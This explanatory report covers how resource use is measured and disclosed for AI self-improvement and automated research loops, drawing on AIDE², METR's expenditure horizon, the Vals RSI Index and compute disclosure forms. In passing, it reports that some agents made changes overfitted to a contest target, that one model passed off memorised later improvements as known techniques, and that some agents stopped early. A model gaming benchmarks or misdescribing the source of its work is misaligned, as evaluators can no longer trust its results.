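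Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) found similar results in a larger experiment, *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, which tested 30 search methods on 12 combinations of model and mathematical problem. No method reliably beat a baseline that repeatedly edited the best program so far across the 12 combinations, and the full version of OpenEvolve ranked last. The researchers gave each method the same number of programs, which should have helped OpenEvolve because its longer prompts were not counted. Some more complex methods did help on particular problems, especially Heilbronn.

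Search has a clearer advantage in other studies. The system in *EvoMAS* (2026), which evolves teams of agents, solved 42.7 percent of a set of SWE-bench tasks with 29 million tokens, while picking the best of ten independent attempts solved 37.8 percent with 40 million. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), GPT-5 proposed ways to train a small language model faster. Search and independent sampling were level at 80 ideas each, but search was clearly ahead at 160 and 240. That comparison matched the number of ideas rather than tokens, so part of the lead may come from longer prompts.

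The best method depends on the task and the model, so a builder may do better to try several than to choose one in advance. Gupta and colleagues simulated this with the budget for five full runs. They started 12 runs with different methods and kept the best 5 at the quarter mark, the best 2 at halfway, and the best 1 at three quarters. The average score was 85.75 percent, compared with 84.35 percent for five full runs of the simple baseline. The gain is small, but it needs no extra budget.

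## Fixed budgets and cost curves

To account for resource use when reporting gains, researchers usually either give every method the same budget and compare the scores, or plot the score against the resources used. The result of a fixed-budget comparison can depend on the budget chosen.

Results from a fixed budget are easy to interpret. If two agents may each spend USD 5 on a task and one scores higher, a larger budget can't explain the difference. But the result applies only to that budget. Suppose agent A scores 40 percent with USD 5 and 42 percent with USD 50, while agent B scores 30 percent with USD 5 and 60 percent with USD 50. A buyer who planned to spend USD 50 per task but relied on the USD 5 test would choose A, even though B scores higher at USD 50.

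Developers can also hold the score roughly constant and compare costs. *SoL-Pi* (Han, 2026) used automated research loops to improve a coding harness called Pi. On 51 tasks, the new harness performed about as well as Pi with 44.7 to 49.0 percent fewer tokens, but its API cost fell by only about a third. This result is useful to someone who is happy with Pi's performance and wants to spend less. How useful it is depends on how close the two scores are, and with 51 tasks a loss of a few points would be hard to detect.

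A cost curve would show that the ranking of agents A and B changes with budget, and whether either is still improving at the highest budget, but it takes more work to produce. The cheapest way is to run an agent once with USD 50 and record its best score as it spends the money. But the first USD 5 of that run can poorly represent a run with a USD 5 limit, because an agent told it has USD 50 may spend the first USD 5 on reading and planning. Separate runs at USD 5, 10, 20 and 50 avoid this problem but cost USD 85 instead of USD 50. A curve of the best score so far also never falls, so a score that was high by luck stays in it until somebody retests it.

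### Why cost per gain misleads

A single ratio of total resource use to total gain accurately summarizes a cost curve only if every unit of gain takes the same amount of resources. Early gains usually take less.

Take an invented agent that makes a program faster. After it has spent $x$ dollars, the speed-up in percent is

$$G(x) = 0.3\,\ln\!\left(1+\frac{x}{100}\right)$$

The average cost of a 1 percent gain is $x/G(x)$. The marginal cost, meaning the cost per percent of further gain at $x$, is $(100+x)/0.3$.

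| Spending | Total gain | Average cost per 1% | Marginal cost per 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| USD 100 | 0.21% | USD 480 | USD 670 |
| USD 650 | 0.60% | USD 1,080 | USD 2,500 |
| USD 2,420 | 0.97% | USD 2,500 | USD 8,400 |
| USD 10,000 | 1.38% | USD 7,200 | USD 34,000 |

A developer who stopped spending at USD 100 could advertise gains at USD 480 per 1 percent. A customer who then tried to buy one more percent would pay about USD 5,400, because the marginal cost keeps rising. The same agent would look 15 times more expensive if the developer stopped at USD 10,000.

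The ratio also favors stopping early, and it can make a weak agent that finds one low-cost improvement look better than a strong agent that keeps going. Reporting the gain from each doubling of the budget avoids most of this problem. For the invented agent, each doubling beyond USD 1,000 adds about 0.2 percentage points, so a buyer can estimate the gain from the next doubling.

### AIDE²: a fixed budget inside the loop

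*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a self-improvement loop with a fixed budget. The inner agent receives a program and a score to improve, and it edits the program until it has spent the task's budget. The budget is in dollars and covers both the agent's tokens and the cost of running the programs it writes, so the agent can't raise its score by running longer experiments that aren't charged to its budget.

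The grading is partly hidden. While it works, the inner agent sees a public score, but the outer loop grades the finished program on private data. With $T$ tasks, the agent's grade is

$$g = \frac{s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_T}{T}$$

where $s_t$ is the private score of the program that the agent submits for task $t$. AIDE² runs each task several times and averages the results, and it accepts a rewritten agent only if the grade beats the best so far. Across three runs of the loop, about a quarter of the graded rewrites that it rejected had beaten the best agent on the public scores. A loop that relied on public scores might have accepted many of them.

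In the main run, which took 8 days, the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and accepted 7. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent developed over two years by engineers at Weco AI, the company behind AIDE², scored 0.749. Two further runs accepted 2 and 4 rewrites.

The 0.778 is the best of many noisy grades, so luck probably accounts for some of the rise. Srikanth and colleagues therefore tested the agents on four held-out benchmarks. The figure after each ± in the table is one standard error, a measure of how much the average would vary if they repeated the test.

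| Benchmark | Limit per run | Starting agent | Final agent | Human-built agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | USD 5 | 1,536 ± 33 | 1,790 ± 9 | 1,511 ± 35 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning competitions) | USD 5 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | USD 15 | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |
| FML-Bench (machine-learning research code) | 100 steps | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |

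This is good evidence that the final agent is better than the starting one, but the evidence that it beats the human-built agent is weaker. The leads on MLE-Bench and FML-Bench could easily be chance, and the weather result comes from three runs on one task. The lead on ALE-Bench is large, but the human-built agent did no better there than the starting agent, which is a stripped-down version of an older system, so it wasn't a strong baseline.

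Part of the improvement comes from making each step cheaper. The starting agent puts its whole history into every prompt, while the final agent uses a short summary. By the end of a run, the final agent's prompts were about 50 times shorter on ALE-Bench and 7 times shorter on MLE-Bench. Under a dollar limit, an agent with cheaper steps can take more of them, which is a real gain for anyone paying for the runs. FML-Bench limits the number of steps instead, so saving money doesn't let the agent take more. The final agent probably spent much less than the starting agent on that benchmark, but the scores don't reflect the savings.

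Srikanth and colleagues also repeated two of the benchmarks with USD 20 per run. On ALE-Bench, with the same model, four times the money and three times the time limit raised the final agent's score by less than 4 percent, from 1,790 to 1,858. Two data points are weak evidence for the shape of a curve, but they suggest that most of the agent's gains on this benchmark come in the first USD 5. On MLE-Bench, when both agents used Claude Fable 5, a much stronger model, their scores differed by less than one standard error. A harness that helps a cheap model on a small budget may do little for a strong model on a larger budget.

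#### The outer loop's own bill

The phrase "fixed evaluation budget" in the AIDE² paper refers to what an inner agent may spend on a task. It says nothing about the cost of the search, which is roughly

$$S = \sum_k \Big(p_k + m\sum_{t=1}^{T} b_t\Big)$$

where $p_k$ is the cost of proposing rewrite $k$, $b_t$ is the budget for task $t$, and $m$ is the number of times the loop runs each task. Proposals that crash before grading cost only $p_k$ and whatever the loop spent finding the crash.

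Neither the main text nor the appendices give $S$, and readers can't calculate it without the number of selection tasks, their budgets and the exact number of repeats, which are also missing. With a hypothetical budget of USD 5 per task and three repeats, grading 100 agents would cost up to USD 15,000 for 10 tasks or USD 45,000 for 30. The paper does say that grading a candidate costs much more than proposing it, which is why the outer loop could use Claude Opus 4.7 while the inner agents used the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash.

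Readers can calculate much more about the later tests. For the four agents that Srikanth and colleagues tested, the caps on the three held-out benchmarks with dollar limits total USD 3,500. The caps for the USD 20 experiments total about USD 19,900.

The missing figure matters because the paper presents self-improvement as a way to counter the diminishing returns of research spending. Testing that idea requires the cost of the search and the cost of two years of human development, and the paper gives neither. Its results support the narrower claim that the final agent gets more out of a small budget than the starting agent does.

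Srikanth and colleagues also tested whether an evolved agent was a better improver. They took the best agent from step 47 of the main run and compared it with the human-built agent in the outer loop. Both improvers began with the same inner agent and did three runs of 50 steps. The final grades averaged 0.780 with the evolved improver and 0.782 with the human-built one.

The evolved improver reached its final level after about 20 steps, compared with 40 for the other. A real difference of that size could halve the cost of a search, but three runs each are too few to establish it, and Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive. Both averages also ended close to the main run's 0.778, so the selection tasks may have left little room for either improver to show an advantage. The paper says more runs would have been "prohibitively costly", but it doesn't report what its runs cost, so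 another team can't tell whether it could afford to settle the question.

### The expenditure horizon

AIDE² compares its agents with a human-built agent, but not with what people could achieve for the same money. In July 2026, METR introduced the expenditure horizon, which makes that comparison. If $A(x)$ is an agent's gain from $x$ dollars and $H(x)$ is the gain from spending the same amount on human work, the horizon is the positive $x$ at which $A(x) = H(x)$. For budgets above the horizon, human work produces the larger gain.

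METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set quality as fast as possible on eight H100 GPUs. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the time from about 45 minutes to under 2 minutes over 82 records.

#### The price of human progress

To estimate the human curve, METR interviewed two prolific contestants about six of their records. Those records took 142 hours and produced a combined speed-up of 9.8 percent, or about 14 hours per 1 percent. METR also asked a language model to estimate the effort behind every record, then scaled up its estimates because they were lower than the contestants'. The result was about 16 hours per 1 percent. At USD 150 an hour, that is USD 2,400, which METR rounds to USD 2,500.

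This covers labour only, while the agents' costs include GPU time. Adding GPU time would probably change the comparison little. The two contestants each spent USD 3,000 to 4,000 on GPUs and set about 25 records between them. If those records gained as much on average as the six in the interviews, GPU time would add only USD 150 to 200 per 1 percent.

Thinking time matters more. One contestant estimated that he also spent about 500 hours over the year thinking and chatting about ideas, which METR left out. Spread over his 18 records, that is about 28 hours each, compared with an average of 24 hours per record in the interviews. Including it would roughly double the price of the human work. METR's figure also omits the time of people who tried but never set a record.

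The price of a gain also depends on where the work starts. Before about the 19th record, a 1 percent gain cost roughly USD 200 of human labour, because contestants were mostly importing known techniques. An agent that started from an early version could therefore show much cheaper gains than an equally capable agent that started from a recent one.

#### What the agents achieved

METR gave six models up to USD 10,000 each, over five days, to improve the 78th record. Each agent had constant access to 32 GPUs. Experiments made up about 70 to 90 percent of most runs' costs, so a report of token spending alone would have left out most of the cost.

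METR reran each apparent improvement at least 40 times to filter out lucky timings. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had seemed to make progress, but retesting showed that their final programs were no faster than the original, so their horizons were zero. The other four models had horizons of USD 600 to 3,300. Retesting was cheap, since 40 training runs of about 86 seconds on eight GPUs take under 8 GPU-hours, or about USD 15 at USD 2 per GPU-hour, not counting start-up time.

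The two best agents were Claude Opus 4.8, which made training about 1.5 percent faster, and GPT-5.5, which made it about 1 percent faster. The speedrun's maintainer thought some of their changes were too closely fitted to the contest's exact target. METR estimates that about 60 percent of Opus's speed-up and 50 percent of GPT-5.5's would be accepted, which leaves about 0.9 and 0.5 percent. At METR's price for human work, those gains would have cost about USD 2,250 and USD 1,250.

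#### How much the horizon depends on the human price

METR recalculated the two horizons with a lower and a higher price for human work. The agent and the human achieve the same gain at the horizon, so dividing the horizon by the human price also gives the agent's gain. The table also lists these gains.

| Human cost per 1% | Opus 4.8 horizon | Opus 4.8 gain | GPT-5.5 horizon | GPT-5.5 gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
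| USD 1,000 | USD 120 | 0.12% | USD 160 | 0.16% |
| USD 2,500 | USD 3,300 | 1.32% | USD 2,300 | 0.92% |
| USD 10,000 | USD 14,400 | 1.44% | USD 9,400 | 0.94% |

Raising the human price tenfold raises Opus's horizon 120-fold. METR argues that the ranking of models is roughly preserved, but the table has only two models, and their ranking does not hold at the lowest price. The horizon is therefore an unreliable measure of an agent's value when nobody knows the human price to within a factor of two.

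The gains vary much less than the horizons. GPT-5.5 had gained about 0.92 percent by USD 2,300 and gained almost nothing from the next USD 7,000. (Opus's USD 14,400 is above METR's spending limit, so that figure probably assumes that the agent would have found nothing more.) GPT-5.5's flat curve supports METR's view that a more efficient harness wouldn't change the horizon much. Making every experiment cheaper moves the curve to the left, but where the curve is nearly flat, it still meets the human line at almost the same place.

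A sensible buyer would stop using the agent before the horizon. For the invented agent described earlier, and a human price of USD 2,500 per 1 percent, the horizon is USD 2,420, but beyond USD 650 each further dollar buys more gain from a person than from the agent. Stopping at USD 650 gives a 0.60 percent gain that would have cost about USD 1,510 in human labour, a saving of USD 860. Continuing to the horizon would use up that saving. METR describes this "cost saving" as a somewhat better measure of an agent's economic value than the horizon, but finds it harder to estimate because it depends on the slope of a noisy curve.

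An agent's memory of improvements from its training data can also distort a horizon. In earlier runs that started from the 12th record, METR found that Claude Opus 4.7 applied techniques from later records and described them as known. METR excluded those runs from its main results. Treating people and agents as alternatives can also distort a horizon, because a person working with an agent may do better than either alone.

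### The Vals RSI Index

METR's experiment follows a few models along a curve. Vals AI's *Vals RSI Index* (2026) instead compares 27 models at a single budget on each of four AI research tasks. The budget consists of hardware and hours, and the agents work in a loop until time runs out.

| Task | Hardware | Time | Final check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compress 100 MB of Wikipedia | 1 H100 | 24 hours | Rerun in a clean environment, with an exact copy required |
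| Train a small language model | 1 H100 | 24 hours | Three retrainings from scratch, scored on hidden text |
| Improve a judge's harness | No GPU | 12 hours | Three evaluations on 24 unseen apps |
| Train a model for financial tasks | 16 workstation GPUs | 30 hours | Three evaluations on 126 unseen questions |

Retraining the submitted programs three times with different random seeds is a strong check because it exposes lucky results. It also catches programs that depend on files left over from earlier experiments.

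Each model did each task once, and the final checks repeat only the measurement of its submission. A second attempt at the task might have led to a different program. The measurements can also be noisy. One harness built by Qwen 3.8 Max scored 73.17, 74.63 and 70.73 percent in its three evaluations, while the two best models on that task were only 0.16 points apart.

Vals AI also publishes a cost for nearly every entry but doesn't define it. The cost almost certainly excludes GPU rental. Kimi K2.5's cost for the financial task is USD 30, and the task provides 480 GPU-hours, so even if the model's own tokens were free, that would be only about 6 cents per GPU-hour. CoreWeave, a cloud company, provided the computing for the project. The published cost is most likely the price of the agent's model calls, though it could also include the outside model calls that some tasks allow.

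Leaving out GPU rental can distort comparisons of value. The language-model task is scored in bits per byte, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. GLM 5.3 improved the score from 1.3699 to 0.9123 for USD 25, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 0.8232 for USD 294. Per unit of improvement, Fable cost about ten times as much. Adding USD 48 to each for 24 hours of H100 rental would reduce that to about four times. Even the corrected ratio is a poor guide to choosing a model, because nobody has shown that GLM could reach 0.8232 at any price.

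Cost per gain is not a meaningful measure on the financial task, because only 7 of the 27 models improved on the starting score of 35.38 percent. Claude Opus 4.7 cost USD 2,901 and lowered the score to 17.42 percent, and GPT-5.5 cost USD 2,411 and ended at 1.50 percent. Kimi K3 cost USD 273 and submitted the original model unchanged, after all its trained versions had done worse in its own tests. The best result, 44.53 percent, came from Claude Opus 5.5 at USD 540.

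Each point is a different model with its own prices and behavior, so the table doesn't show that spending more makes the result worse, or what any one model would have done with more or less money. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 have identical scores and costs, to the dollar, on both the compression and language-model tasks. Two independent 24-hour runs would be very unlikely to match like that, and Vals AI doesn't explain it.

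### Budgets that agents don't use

The budget stated in each of these designs is a limit, and agents often spend less. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Each agent had USD 3,000 for model calls, separate credit for GPUs, and six days, including a one-day extension. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers and rejected both.

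The two main runs used Claude Opus 4.8. One spent just over a third of its USD 3,000 budget and the other about 40 percent, although the agents could check their remaining budgets at any time and their instructions encouraged them to use what was left. The agents stopped even though their own reviews had never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection.

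A repeat of the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol had the opposite problem. Its harness restarted the agent whenever it stopped early, and the agent spent the whole USD 3,000 in just over two days, leaving nearly 100 hours unused. Most of the money went on trying different hypotheses, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper. The first attempt had the same budget but spent about USD 1,200 over six days, so the two attempts are not matched in either money or time.

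Kirgis and colleagues doubt that using more of the budget would have fixed the papers, because the reviewers objected mainly to the choice of data and experiments. The run that spent its whole budget had many of the same faults, which fits this view, though it used a different model and harness. A report that described the Claude runs as USD 3,000 attempts would overstate their spending on model calls by a factor of about 2.5 to 3.

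Harness design can change how much of a budget an agent uses. METR's harness nudged agents to continue because they often declared themselves finished too soon. Kirgis and colleagues also cite a leaderboard where somebody had to prompt GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped before the time limit. Comparing an agent that gets such prompts with one that doesn't partly measures how long each keeps working.

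Crashes can leave money unspent too. In the AIDE² experiments with USD 20 limits, 48 of the starting agent's ALE-Bench runs ended early because their prompts had grown too long for the model. Srikanth and colleagues scored the best program each run had found by then. This is a fair way to treat a fault in the agent's design, but we can't tell from those runs what the agent would have done with the full USD 20. Each run's record should therefore give the spending limit, the amount spent, and what ended the run: the budget, the time limit, a crash or the agent's decision to stop.

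## Writing the resource statement

A resource statement is the part of a paper or report that lists the resources a project used, what they were used for, and how they were measured. Many papers already report some of this, but in forms that readers can't combine. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) describes an audit of 240 language-processing papers that reported using GPUs. Some gave running times, others the number of runs or tokens, and the auditors generally couldn't convert these into GPU-hours without making their own assumptions. The auditors therefore compared papers by the type and number of GPUs, which shows what hardware the researchers had but not how much they used it.

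A statement about a self-improvement loop needs ten entries:

1. The claim that the figures support.
2. The boundary, given as a start date, an end date and a list of what the totals leave out.
3. Itemised costs, with search and execution on separate lines. Yang and colleagues divide execution cost by the number of tasks attempted, so failed attempts count too. Hours of human repair need their own line.
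4. Units and conversions. The logged quantity comes first, then the converted figure and the rate, as in "700 GPU-hours, or USD 1,400 at USD 2 per hour".
5. Hardware and location, meaning the type and number of chips and the region whose grid supplied them.
6. Model versions, and prices on a stated date. A provider can update a model without renaming it, so "deepseek-v4-pro-0813", the label in Yang and colleagues' paper, is more useful than "DeepSeek V4 Pro".
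7. Energy, as a range, with the method behind it.
8. The number of runs that the team started, finished and lost, and which run produced the published result.
9. The stopping rule, when the team set it, and what ended each run.
10. Where the logs are, and what they miss.

The resource statement begins with the claim because the claim determines which costs to include. For example, SelfSearch's USD 4.03 is the price of producing two agents. Yang and colleagues then entered one of them in a comparison on Terminal-Bench, where it tied for first place. If they picked that agent because it had already scored slightly higher than the other on the same benchmark, the price of the result should also include the earlier tests of both agents, which cost about USD 4.60.

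*Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph* (2026), a study of AI systems that check X-ray reports, covers several of these entries in a single paragraph. The researchers took their GPU-hours from the cluster's job accounting, listed them by type of run, and kept a separate total for each GPU model. The study used 279.6 GPU-hours on its most-used GPU model. Its three replicated training runs took only 44.8 of those, while the pilots for one other experiment took 48.4.

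### What conferences ask for

NeurIPS rejects any paper submitted without the conference's checklist. Under the April 2026 version, authors should give the type of processor, the memory, the running time and the compute for each experimental run. They should also estimate the total compute and disclose whether the whole project used more than the paper reports, for instance on failed experiments. They may answer "no" if they explain why, and doing so generally isn't grounds for rejection.

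Authors can answer these questions truthfully and still leave out most of a loop's resource use. If they ran everything through a paid API, they have no GPUs of their own to list, and the compute question doesn't mention tokens, prices or energy. Authors who disclose that the project used more compute don't have to say how much more. The checklist's question about language models that are important to the method covers what the models did, but not how many tokens they used.

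CVPR (2026), a leading computer-vision conference, introduced a separate compute form as a pilot. Authors must submit the form, but they only have to complete the hardware section and confirm that their answers are accurate. Optional sections cover the compute used for the main result, the compute used for the whole project (including failed experiments), and training logs. The form has no fields for tokens, API spending or energy. One completed form is public because it accompanied a workshop paper. It lists a single A100, and every field for hours and FLOP is blank.

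Even a completed form could mislead readers about a self-improvement loop. Authors who did several training runs must report the final model, so a loop's report would omit the compute used in the search. CVPR also gives efficiency awards based partly on compute per unit of improvement, which favours stopping early.

CVPR withholds its compute reporting forms from reviewers and publishes only aggregate results, so that no paper is rejected for using a lot of compute. This is sensible when a paper's claim is unrelated to resource use. But if a paper claims that a loop searches efficiently, the loop's resource use is part of the evidence, and reviewers need to see it.

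ACL's *Reproducibility Checklist* for its 2021 conference on computational linguistics is older, but in some ways it suits self-improvement loops better. It included the average running time or estimated energy use, and the exact number of training and evaluation runs.

### The EU's documentation form

The EU's *Model Documentation Form* belongs to a voluntary code of practice that helps providers of general-purpose models comply with the AI Act. It has fields for:

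- training time, in calendar days and in hardware days (such as 200,000 H100 days)
- training compute, in FLOP, to at least two significant figures
- training energy, in megawatt-hours, also to at least two significant figures
- the compute needed for a benchmark task that the provider chooses, such as generating 100,000 tokens
- the method behind each compute and energy figure

Providers don't publish the form. They give its compute and energy entries only on request, to the EU's AI Office or to national authorities. The AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

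Bundesnetzagentur's *Energy and resource efficiency* explains that, under the Act, a provider that doesn't know a model's energy use can base the figure on the computing resources the model used. But the form lets the provider enter "N/A" in the energy field if a hardware or computing supplier hasn't provided critical information, as long as the provider describes what is missing. A Member of the European Parliament complained about this difference between the Act and the form, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*. The inquiry closed in October 2026, with the outcome given in the title of the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026).

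The exemption is hard to justify for a provider that can fill in the rest of the form. The 200,000 H100 days in the form's example come to 4.8 million GPU-hours. At 700 watts each, the GPUs used at most about 3,400 megawatt-hours, which is a crude figure but much better than "N/A". The rules may still change, because the Commission has been consulting on how to measure AI's energy use and on a possible energy label, according to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*.

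Like the legal compute thresholds, the form doesn't count the resources used by a loop that changes only a harness. If a loop changes the weights, the training totals may include some of the resources used in the search, but nobody could tell how much was used on rejected candidates.

| Entry | NeurIPS checklist | CVPR form | EU form |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hardware | Yes | Required | Yes, with training time |
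| Separate search and execution costs | No | No | No |
| Failed experiments | Only whether they used extra compute | Optional, in hours | No separate field |
| API tokens and prices | No | No | No |
| Energy | No | No | Training only |
| Stopping rule | No | No | No |
| Who sees the answers | Reviewers and readers | A separate committee | EU and national authorities, on request |

### What readers can learn from the Hyperagents estimate

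Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, give a short cost estimate for a loop of 100 rounds. In each round, an agent rewrote its own code, including the part that plans the rewriting, and the new version then attempted two kinds of task. One was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. The other was to write a reward function, a program that scores a simulated robot's behaviour while the robot learns to walk. Rewriting took about 33 million tokens in all, and testing took 0.506 million per round:

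$$33 + 100 \times 0.506 = 83.6\ \text{million tokens}$$

A reader can work out from these figures that testing took 61 percent of the tokens and that one rewrite took about 330,000. Zhang and colleagues ran this loop and four alternatives five times each. If every run used a similar amount, the comparison took about 2.1 billion tokens, 25 times the published total.

The price is much harder to work out because the estimate doesn't separate the types of token. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did the rewriting, and at its January 2026 prices, 33 million tokens would cost USD 10 if they were all cache reads and USD 495 if they were all output. Zhang and colleagues published their experiment logs, so somebody may be able to narrow the range.

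Reporting the total as 83.6 million also makes it look more certain than it is. Multiplying by 100 assumes that every candidate took the full test, but the loop first gave each one 10 papers and three robot tasks, and skipped the rest if the candidate failed all the papers or all the robot tasks. If half the candidates failed this first round, the total would be about 61 million. The estimate also seems to include only one set of 100 papers, although the loop used scores on a second set to choose parents. Testing every candidate on both sets would raise the total to about 134 million.

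The number of tokens per paper probably also changed during the run, because the first agent made one model call per task, while later agents reviewed papers in several stages with checklists. Even for the first agent, the estimate of 5,000 tokens per paper seems low, since the full text of a research paper is often 10,000 tokens or more.

The robot simulations may be the most important omission. The robot tasks account for less than 1 percent of the tokens, but each one also trains a simulated robot. One run of the loop could therefore include up to 600 robot training runs, and a token count doesn't include their processor time. The estimate also has no figures for energy, hardware or pilot runs.

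### A completed statement

All the figures in this example are invented. A team used an outer loop to improve a coding agent's harness. The agent used an open model on rented GPUs, and the outer loop used a paid API.

| Entry | Invented statement |
| --- | --- |
| Claim | The final agent solves 55 percent of 600 held-out tasks, and the starting agent solves 41 percent. The final agent also costs less per task. No claim that the loop beats other search methods. |
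| Boundary | 2 to 27 March 2026, from the first pilot to the held-out test. Leaves out training the open model, making the hardware, and wages. |
| Costs | Search: USD 1,700. Final test: USD 120. Execution, per attempted task: USD 0.11 for the starting agent, USD 0.09 for the final one. Human repairs and review: 31 hours. |
| Units and conversions | 700 GPU-hours from the scheduler, including idle time, at USD 2 each. API tokens: 10 million new input, 32 million cache writes, 400 million cache reads, 10 million output. |
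| Hardware and location | One server with eight H100s in Frankfurt. API provider's location unknown. |
| Models and prices | Agent: open model A, release of 10 February. Outer loop: model B, version 0115. Prices on 2 March, per million tokens in the order above: USD 3.00, 3.75, 0.30 and 15.00. |
| Energy | 490 to 930 kWh. GPU counters: 315 kWh. Rest of the server: 105 to 210 kWh, estimated. PUE for both: 1.1 to 1.3, assumed. API calls: 30 to 250 kWh, estimated from the bill. |
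| Runs | Three started, two finished. One failed in round 22, when a candidate broke the test program. The published agent comes from the run with the higher score on the search tasks. |
| Stopping rule | 40 rounds per run and USD 2,000 in total, set on 1 March. Both finished runs reached 40 rounds. |
| Logs | Public archive of every API call and GPU job, without the prompts. Provider's invoice in a confidential annex. The log and the invoice agree to within 2 percent. |

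The itemised costs go in a second table:

| Invented item | GPU-hours | API calls | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pilots | 60 | USD 40 | USD 160 |
| Proposing changes | – | USD 310 | USD 310 |
| Testing 9 kept candidates | 50 | – | USD 100 |
| Testing 71 rejected candidates | 410 | – | USD 820 |
| The failed run | 120 | USD 70 | USD 310 |
| Search total | 640 | USD 420 | USD 1,700 |
| Final test of both agents | 60 | – | USD 120 |
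| Project total | 700 | USD 420 | USD 1,820 |

Readers can calculate from this that the search pays for itself after 85,000 tasks, counting only the lower cost per task. A reader who thinks the failed run was bad luck can exclude its USD 310 cost, which lowers the break-even point to 69,500 tasks. If the API provider later halves its prices, the cost of repeating the search falls to USD 1,490.

### Objections to disclosure

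Resource statements can be quick to write, though researchers may object that they take too much work. CVPR estimates that the required parts of its form take about five minutes, and the section on the compute behind the main result another 10 to 15. Three weeks before the deadline, CVPR acknowledged that some authors might not have time to gather detailed data, but it kept the form mandatory. Authors could estimate their figures from cloud bills or cluster logs, or multiply the training time by the number of GPUs.

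Writing the statement takes little work if the data already exists, as it did for the X-ray study. It can take a lot if a team starts only after the experiments end, because a provider's bill doesn't show which calls tested rejected candidates. A team that plans to publish a statement should therefore set up its logs before the first pilot.

Companies also worry, with some reason, about revealing trade secrets. Training compute is about $6ND$, so anyone who knows a model's training FLOP and its number of training tokens can estimate its size. For example, $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP and 14.8 trillion tokens give about 37 billion parameters used per token. A company that wants to hide its model's size therefore can't publish both figures.

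Companies can give less exact figures to the public than to an auditor. Similarly, the EU form already lets the AI Office get training compute to two significant figures while national authorities get only the order of magnitude, and the AI Act's confidentiality rules protect both figures. A company could also publish a ratio, such as "the loop used 3.2 times as much compute as the baseline", and put the amounts in a confidential annex. The ratio reveals little about the company's systems but shows whether a comparison used equal budgets. However, the public has to trust whoever reads the annex.

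Another objection is that resource statements invite false precision. The Hyperagents total has three significant figures, although reasonable assumptions put it anywhere from 61 to 134 million tokens. The EU form could make this worse, because it requires at least two significant figures for energy and has no field for a range. A provider can still give the range when describing its method.

Reporting an uncertain figure is better than leaving it out, because readers may treat a missing figure as zero. Casper and colleagues point out that financial accounts also contain estimates, such as the "fair value" of assets. They suggest that regulators publish guidance on estimation methods and acceptable margins of error.

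A developer could also choose a range so wide that it is almost certain to be right but tells readers very little. This is easier to detect if the developer publishes how much each part contributes to the range. In the invented statement, the API calls account for half of the gap between 490 and 930 kWh, so a reader who learned how much energy the provider used for them could halve the range.

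## Checking a claim as a reviewer

How thoroughly a reviewer can check a resource statement depends on what they have access to. With only the paper, a reviewer can find figures that contradict each other by doing an hour of arithmetic. With logs and code, they can compare the figures with records made during the work, and with a budget they can repeat part of the work.

### With only the paper

The completed statement in the previous section, with its invented figures, allows at least five checks.

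| Check | Calculation | Stated figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens times dated prices | 10 × 3.00 + 32 × 3.75 + 400 × 0.30 + 10 × 15.00 = USD 420 | USD 420 |
| Items against the total | 160 + 310 + 100 + 820 + 310 = USD 1,700 | USD 1,700 |
| GPU-hours against GPUs times days | 8 × 26 × 24 = 4,992 at most | 700 |
| GPU energy against rated power | 700 × 0.7 kW = 490 kWh at most | 315 kWh |
| Scores against the number of tasks | 55% of 600 = 330 and 41% of 600 = 246 | Both are whole tasks |

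All five pass. Using 700 of the 4,992 available GPU-hours is plausible for a server that stood unused between runs, but using 5,500 would be impossible. Energy use can be checked against a minimum as well as a maximum. An idle H100 draws 72.5 watts, so 700 reserved GPU-hours use at least about 51 kWh.

The last check works because a score is the number of solved tasks divided by the number attempted, so only some values are possible. Li, Li and Li (2026) note in *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* that with 50 tasks, each solved task moves the score by 2 points. A single run can't score 71 percent on such a test. Averages over several runs are also limited to certain values. On 50 visual puzzles, Wang and colleagues' knowledge-sharing system averaged 86.7 percent over three runs, with a standard deviation of 4.2 points. Scores of 82, 88 and 90 percent would give those figures.

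In Li and colleagues' table of published results for the Darwin Gödel Machine, one variant scored 39.7 percent on SWE-bench. The system tests its agents on up to 200 tasks, but no whole number of solved tasks out of 200 gives that score, since 79 would be 39.5 percent and 80 would be 40.0. But 79 out of 199 is 39.7 percent, so perhaps one task returned no result and was left out of the count. A single task hardly changes the score, but a reviewer could reasonably ask how the team scored tasks that crashed, because leaving out many of them would raise it.

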